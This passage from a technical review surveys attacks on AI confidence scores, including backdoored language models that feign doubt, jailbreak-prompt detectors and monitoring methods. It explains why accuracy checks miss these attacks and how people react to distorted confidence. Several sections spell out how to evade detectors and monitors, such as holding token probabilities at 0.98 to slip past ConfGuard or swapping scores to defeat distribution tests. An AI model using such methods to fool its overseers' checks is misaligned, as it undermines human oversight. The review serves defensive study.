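With $d = 0.9$ and $z = 0.95$, one inserted token can move confidence only within the range 0.86 to 0.96, but a twelve-token instruction could move it anywhere from 0.27 to 0.99. Deleting 90% of the tokens would also make most exam questions unanswerable. If the operator deletes only 20%, one inserted token could move confidence anywhere from 0.19 to 0.99. These ranges are calculated, not measured, but they show why a guarantee that works for small changes to a picture is weak against an inserted sentence.

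Published results for text labels show a similar decline. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified a RoBERTa model that sorts news articles into four topics, an easy task in which most words aren't needed to identify the topic. The certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one edited token, 38.8% against four and 14.6% against five. Certificates of this type can take about 2,000 runs of the model per input. The paper also offers a faster method that needs one run to decide whether to approve a label, but it allows false approvals on up to 5% of inputs on average. Against five inserted tokens, it approved only 4.5% of articles, which is less than the false approvals allowed, so the guarantee means very little there. Both methods certify the predicted topic but not the model's confidence in it.

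Researchers have also applied smoothing to generative language models. *CluCERT* (2025) uses it to certify their robustness, and *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports the share of examples it could certify against changes in wording and format. A certificate that an answer stays the same doesn't limit the model's confidence in that answer. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a more suitable property, which requires the whole output distribution to stay within a set divergence of the original for every input within a set distance. It also notes that ordinary adversarial training doesn't explicitly enforce calibration on altered inputs.

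Long answers are harder to certify because a certificate for the exact text has to cover every token. If certification succeeded independently at 99% of positions, it would succeed for a whole 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

Stated confidence is easier to handle in one respect, because smoothing works for any number between 0 and 1, including one that a model writes. The operator could average the percentages the model states for many altered copies of a prompt. But SmoothLLM, a similar method, changed the stated confidence on most unattacked prompts in Obadinma and Zhu's tests. A certificate would bound how much an attack could change the average, but the average could be a worse confidence score than the original.

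Text added to a prompt can also break a conformal guarantee, even when the question stays the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions, then showed them invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers but targeted the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence cut coverage on those questions from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so average coverage can hide a large drop on a small group of questions. The messages also changed answers, with one of the models switching on about 75% of questions, so this wasn't an answer-preserving attack. The messages are far too long for the deletion bound above to help.

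The deletion bound holds for any model, including a backdoored one. If a trigger were a single token and the operator deleted 90% of tokens at random from each copy of the input, nine in ten copies would lack the trigger. A trigger made of ordinary syntax or style would be harder to delete. If the owner has trained false doubt into the model for a whole group of people, there is no trigger to remove, so an audit such as Confidential Guardian has to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

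### A detector that looks for too much certainty

Clean fine-tuning and ONION barely weakened Zeng's backdoor, and pruning weakened it only partly. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that monitors token probabilities as the model generates text. They noticed that a model backdoored to produce a fixed sentence gives almost every token of that sentence a very high probability. They call this sequence lock and attribute it to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the same sentence, three passes of training expose the model to that sentence 3,000 times but to each clean example only three times.

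ConfGuard stops the output after ten consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. The tests covered three open models and five kinds of trigger, including a rare word, a sentence structure and literary styles. The table gives ConfGuard's average detection rate, followed by the share of clean prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Social reasoning (SIQA) | Chat (UltraChat) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
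|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

On Llama, ONION caught only 4% to 20% of the same triggered outputs on average. ConfGuard increased the average reply time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. If triggers are rare, however, most alarms could be false. With a trigger in one of every 1,000 prompts, even a 1.7% false alarm rate would produce about 17 false alarms for each real one. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had a high false alarm rate on CommonsenseQA because it had already trained on similar questions, so its certainty was genuine.

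All of these tests used backdoors that write a fixed text, so the following claims about confidence attacks are inferences. ConfGuard would almost certainly miss Zeng's backdoor, because the answer is a single letter, too short for a run of ten tokens, and the trigger lowers its probability instead of raising it. In longer answers, a backdoor that lowered token probabilities without changing the text would keep resetting the count, so ConfGuard would be less likely to flag those outputs than normal ones.

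Reversing the rule to flag long runs of uncertain tokens wouldn't solve this, because a model also produces such runs when a question is hard or has many good answers. The probabilities alone don't show whether the doubt is genuine. CleanGen, a rival method in the tests, compares each token's probability with that from a clean second model. This kind of comparison might expose false doubt if it looked for unusually low probabilities, but Wang's group didn't test that, and CleanGen more than doubled the running time.

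ConfGuard has a better chance against a backdoor that raises token probabilities throughout a long answer, because that could create the pattern it detects. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for a probability of 0.98 per token, so that ConfGuard's count would never start. The geometric mean would still be 0.98, which would pass almost any confidence gate.

### Watching entropy while the model reads

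A different detector examines the prompt instead of the answer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for text that an automated search has added to the end of a request to get past a model's safety training. At every token of the prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next one, and the entropy of these probabilities tends to rise and stay high in the added text. The detector uses the operator's system prompt as a baseline. It subtracts the median entropy there from each user token's entropy and divides by a measure of spread, which gives a standardised value $Z_t$. It then keeps a running total,

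$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3. Values of −0.5, 0.3, −0.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 give totals of 0, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5, so the alarm sounds at the sixth token and places the start of the added text at the fourth. A single spike of 2.5 followed by negative values raises no alarm.

The tests used 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones for each of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose harmless prompts whose text was, on average, about as improbable as that of the attacks, which made a simple improbability filter useless. The entropy detector separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set it off were attacks, with the alarm inside the added text, and the rest were harmless. Adding up small deviations mattered more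 than using entropy. On the same model, a running total of each token's improbability had an AUROC of 0.918, against 0.878 for entropy.

Nobody has reported testing this detector on prompts that change confidence, so we can again only infer how well it would work against them. It might catch some of the strings of unconnected uncertainty words that Obadinma and Zhu found by search, if a string were long enough for the deviations to add up. It is less likely to detect their natural sentences, and a short, ordinary request for a low score would produce little deviation to add up. It would probably also miss Zeng's trigger, because the distribution over the options is flattened only at the position where the model is about to answer, and one high value may not reach the threshold.

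This detector would also never check the reusable phrases that Obadinma and Zhu added to the system prompt, because it treats the system prompt as normal text. An attacker who can edit that prompt would therefore change the detector's baseline. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also leave text from retrieved documents and tools to future work, although outsiders can often write to these sources without access to the prompt.

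## Why accuracy checks miss these attacks, and which checks can catch them

Certificates guarantee little at the distances that published attacks use, and the trigger detectors target other kinds of attack. Most operators would therefore depend on routine monitoring to notice that someone had tampered with their model's confidence. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, reports that performance monitoring mainly compares a model's predictions with known right answers. Over $n$ answers, that comparison computes

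$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i]$$

The accuracy formula doesn't include confidence, so an attack that leaves every answer $\hat{y}(x_i)$ unchanged can't change the measured accuracy, however many labelled questions the operator collects.

Accuracy can stay the same while a confidence gate, which accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, fails. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and the gate accepts 700. Without changing any answers, an attacker pushes the confidence of 130 accepted right answers below the threshold and that of 130 rejected wrong answers above it. Accuracy is still 80%, but the gate now accepts 130 more wrong answers than before.

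| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Answers accepted | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 35 | 165 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 95% | 76% |

The accepted answers are now less accurate than the model's answers as a whole, so the operator would do better without the gate. Overall accuracy and the number of accepted answers have not changed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured a larger drop in the accuracy of accepted answers, from 74% to 18%, on yes-or-no questions, half of which InternVL had answered correctly. Even pictures made to attack a different confidence score left the gate worse than no gate in 8 of 12 combinations, after the researchers adjusted for each model's normal error rate.

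The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore a better measure to monitor, but the operator has to compute it on the inputs the system receives in use. If an attacker alters pictures or prompts as they arrive, the operator's own test questions are unaffected, and every statistic computed from them looks normal. Testing only on those questions would also miss an attack that changes answers. An answer-preserving attack is harder to detect because overall accuracy stays the same even when the operator has labels for the attacked inputs and measures it on them.

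### When calibration improves under attack

Expected calibration error (ECE), unlike accuracy, depends on confidence. It detects false doubt well, because lowering the confidence of an accurate model opens a large gap between confidence and accuracy, but it can miss false confidence. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, with a confidence of 0.97 on the right answers and 0.57 on the wrong ones. With ten equal bins, the ECE is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.057. If an attacker pushes every score to 0.99, all the answers share one bin with an accuracy of 0.95, and the ECE falls to 0.04. Yet the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5, and a gate with a threshold of 0.90, which used to reject all five wrong answers, now accepts them.

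In general, if every answer ends up at the same high confidence $c$ and accuracy is $q$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = c - q \le 1 - q$$

The more accurate a model is, the less calibration error an overconfidence attack can produce. On Caltech-101, the attack by Obadinma and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's average confidence to 99.2%, which is 2.6 points above its accuracy. That gap predicts an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026. They measured 0.028, which was lower than before the attack. On CIFAR-100, where the network was less accurate, the predicted ECE was 0.115 and the measured ECE was 0.124.

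AUROC catches the example above, but it would miss any attack that keeps the scores in the same order, such as one that gave right answers a score of 0.992 and wrong ones 0.988. AUROC also needs wrong answers to compare with right ones, and an accurate model produces few. At 95% accuracy, 200 labelled questions include about ten wrong answers, and the AUROC of meaningless scores would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.09. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.03. Counting the wrong answers that pass the threshold actually in use is simpler and measures the harm directly.

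### A trigger in one question out of a hundred

Averages hide rare events. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with an ECE of 0.050, and 1% of questions carry a trigger that lowers confidence to 0.28. If these answers have a bin to themselves, the gap there is 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62, and the overall error becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.050 + 0.01 \times 0.62 \approx 0.056$$

With 1,000 labelled answers, the standard error of the accuracy estimate alone is about 0.009, so an operator couldn't distinguish a rise of 0.006 from chance. An attack on 1% of answers, like the one on willows in Rabanser's experiment, can raise the ECE by at most 0.02. If the attack affects 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, AUROC can change by at most about 0.02 too, because only 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the pairs of right and wrong answers include an affected answer.

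Dilution protects ordinary backdoors too. One that made the same 1% of answers wrong would lower accuracy only from 90% to 89.1%.

Checking each confidence bin separately reveals some of the distortion. Ten of the 1,000 answers would have a confidence of 0.28, and about nine of them would be right. A calibrated model would get about three right, and its chance of getting nine or more is below one in 10,000. This check works if few ordinary answers have such low confidence and if the labelled sample includes questions with the trigger. False confidence is harder to find this way because the affected answers fall in the highest bin, which already contains the most answers.

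### What an operator can see without labels

A gate's rejection rate can be measured without labels, and large-scale false doubt shows up there first. If a gate normally rejects 10% of questions and an attack lowers confidence on all of them, the rate jumps to 100%, and operators will investigate. A trigger in 1% of questions would raise the rate only to 10.9%. A service with 1,000 questions a day would need about ten days of data before that rise reached three standard errors, and ordinary changes in what users ask could easily shift the rate by more.

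False doubt also leaves more evidence than false confidence. It sends right answers to human reviewers, whose decisions label those answers as right without extra work. A growing share of good answers in the review queue is a strong sign that confidence is too low. Wrong answers with false confidence skip review, so the operator may learn of them only from complaints. The lender that Rabanser and colleagues describe would keep the evidence of false doubt hidden, because it runs both the model and the queue and does not want to report what the reviewers find. They also cite 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues, in which poisoned training data made a classifier send many of its inputs to a resource-intensive fallback.

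Operators can also watch the whole distribution of scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor for classifiers that flag unsafe text. It stores a reference sample of 100 or 200 scores from normal operation, then compares each recent window of the same size with it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest difference between the two:

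$$D = \max_s \bigl| F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{now}}(s) \bigr|$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. The reference sample never changes during monitoring, which has the side benefit that an attacker can't shift it little by little.

When comparing two windows of $w$ scores each, a single test at the 5% level raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/w}$, or 0.136 with 200 scores per window. Changing a share $p$ of the scores can move $D$ by at most $p$. The monitor would therefore quickly detect an attack on most of the traffic, but would usually miss one that affected less than about an eighth of it. For an attack on 1% of questions, each window would need about 37,000 scores before the shift alone could reach the threshold.

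A careful attacker could evade this test at any scale. Suppose the attacker in the gate example swapped the scores of 130 right answers with those of 130 wrong ones. The set of 1,000 scores would not change, so $D$ would be zero. No test that uses only the scores can detect such a swap, because it has no information about which scores belong to right answers. Nobody appears to have carried out this attack, which would require control over many inputs at once and good information about which answers are right.

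Distribution monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. The 2025 review notes that the shifts they detect may not affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to fix this with a monitor that should raise an alarm only when a model's performance deteriorates. The monitor looks for new inputs on which models disagree with one another more than they did on familiar ones. An answer-preserving attack doesn't reduce accuracy, so a perfect monitor of this type would correctly raise no alarm. Reducing false alarms in this way can therefore make an attack on confidence harder to notice.

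Someone who swaps in a tampered model is easier to catch. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that the log probabilities of a one-token reply to a one-token prompt are enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. A customer could repeat such a request every hour at almost no cost. Fine-tuning also shifts probabilities on ordinary prompts, so this check should reveal a backdoor like Zeng's even if nobody knows the trigger. It can't detect tampering that happened before the customer's first measurement or show whether a change is malicious, and only some services return the log probabilities it needs.

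Checks on the inputs can work better than the weakest results suggest. Obadinma's group tried three detectors, including the frequency detector that performed close to chance on the overconfidence attack. Another detector measures how far the network's internal activations for a picture lie from those for ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 0.90 for the black-box underconfidence attack and 0.78 for the overconfidence attack. Against the white-box overconfidence attack on traffic signs, all three detectors had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. However, these detectors learned from examples of attacks, and an attacker who knew about them could try to avoid them. Visual explanations were less useful because heat maps of the regions that mattered most to the network's decision looked almost the same before and after the attacks.

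### Comparing the same question with and without the suspect part

An operator can check for attacks on prompts by running a question twice, once with the full prompt and once with a plain version that leaves out any template, worked example or retrieved text from outside. An answer-preserving attack would produce the same answer with a very different confidence score, and the comparison needs no labels. It would expose a trigger in a downloaded template, as long as the plain version doesn't also contain the trigger. Harmless changes to a prompt also shift confidence, so the operator would first have to measure how much.

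Attacks that also change answers are easier to find, and accuracy checks can catch them if the checks include affected prompts. The word-edit search by Obadinma and Zhu changed many answers, which would be clear from comparing the answers before and after the edits. Testing Mistral on 200 labelled questions containing Zeng's inserted trigger would reveal the drop in its accuracy.

The table compares the main cases. The last column is mostly inferred from how each attack works, because few of the studies tested a monitor against their own attack.

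| Case | Attacker and access | Direction | Did the answers stay the same? | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Outsider who alters images, with the weights or substitute networks | Reversed ranking | Yes, apart from slight variation with dropout | Accuracy of accepted answers |
| Obadinma and colleagues | Outsider who alters images and sees the probabilities | Either or both | Yes | Rejection rate for false doubt, accuracy of accepted answers for false confidence |
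| Zeng and colleagues | Publisher of a fine-tuned model | False doubt | Mostly, depending on trigger and model | Same question with and without the template |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Owner of the model | False doubt | Accuracy did, individual answers unknown | Calibration within each group |
| Obadinma and Zhu, searched prompts | Anyone who can edit the prompt and read replies | False doubt | Often not, unless the search required it | Same question with the original prompt |
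| Obadinma and Zhu, plain requests | Anyone who can add a sentence to the prompt | Mainly false doubt | Mostly, on GPT-3.5 | Reading the prompt |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Outsider who alters images, with the weights | Reversed ranking | Yes, to the character | Accuracy of accepted answers, or a second model the attacker can't reach |

The last column does not list accuracy on a clean test set. Checking accepted answers is the most general remedy, but it takes labour. An operator could send reviewers a random 2% of accepted answers, including those with very high confidence. In the gate example, that would be 14 of the 700 accepted answers. Reviewers would find an average of 0.7 errors in such a batch before the attack and 3.3 after it. A few batches would be enough to detect this attack, but sampling at the same rate would take far longer to find a rare trigger.

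### Whether people act on the score

A distorted confidence score does harm only if a person or system acts on it. Several experiments have varied the confidence that people see. The one closest to an answer-preserving attack is in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), where 126 people were asked to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

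| Average displayed confidence | Noticed the mismatch | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | not compared | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | no mismatch | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 41% | not compared | 7.2 points |

A shift of ten points in either direction, with accuracy unchanged, thus removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, and most people didn't notice it. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the mismatch, and fewer followed overconfident wrong advice. But participants also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results didn't improve significantly.

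Reversing confidence does more damage than shifting it uniformly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice that was right half the time and labelled with high, medium or low confidence. When right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When those labels were reversed, it rose by only two points.

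Low confidence on right advice seems to have done more harm than high confidence on wrong advice. One index covers people whose own first answer was wrong, and equals 1 when they reject right advice as often as they accept it. It was 0.54 with well-matched labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. A similar index for giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice rose only from 0.14 to 0.46. The difference may partly reflect how hard the puzzles were. People in a pilot study solved about 26% of them unaided, so most had no right answer to give up.

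People can learn to correct a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from the displayed confidence alone whether an AI was right, and got feedback after each of 50 tries. The AI was right half the time.

| Displayed confidence | Correct judgments, first ten tries | Last ten tries |
|---|---|---|
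| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model what people believe with a straight line on a log-odds scale. If the AI displays confidence $c$, a person thinks it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust and $w$ is how strongly the person responds to the displayed number. If every score is too high, a person can adapt mainly by lowering $b$. Adapting to reversed scores requires a negative $w$, which means treating high confidence as a sign that the answer is wrong. In the reversed group, 44% never learned to do this, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, their average $w$ was close to zero, so they had stopped using the score but hadn't learned to interpret it in reverse.

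Real attacks would seldom give people this chance, because feedback is often late or missing, and a trigger that affects one answer in a hundred provides almost no examples to learn from. Someone who had learned to correct for an attack would also be misled when it was switched off.

Confidence expressed in words has a less consistent effect. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) summarises recent experiments as showing that people rely on a model more or less depending on how confident it appears. UC Irvine (2025) reports a study in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models but estimated it better when the answers included uncertain phrasing. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance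 were highest with medium uncertainty, whether the model's accuracy was high or low. An attacker who made an assistant sound certain about everything might therefore reduce people's trust in it. But each participant saw only one level of uncertainty, so the experiment tested the effect of the model's general tone, not of uncertainty that varies between good and bad answers.

Other studies found that confidence matters little to whether people trust a model or follow its answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied question-answering games with AI partners and found that confidence wasn't a strong predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence shown with each prediction had minimal impact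 on trust, while the model's stated and observed accuracy had a larger impact.

The findings differ partly because the participants had different information. Li and Steyvers gave people only the confidence score, and it had a large effect. People relied on the score less when they could also read an explanation or see the model's track record. An answer-preserving attack leaves that other information mostly intact, which gives an attentive person some protection. A confidence gate lacks this protection because it uses only the score.
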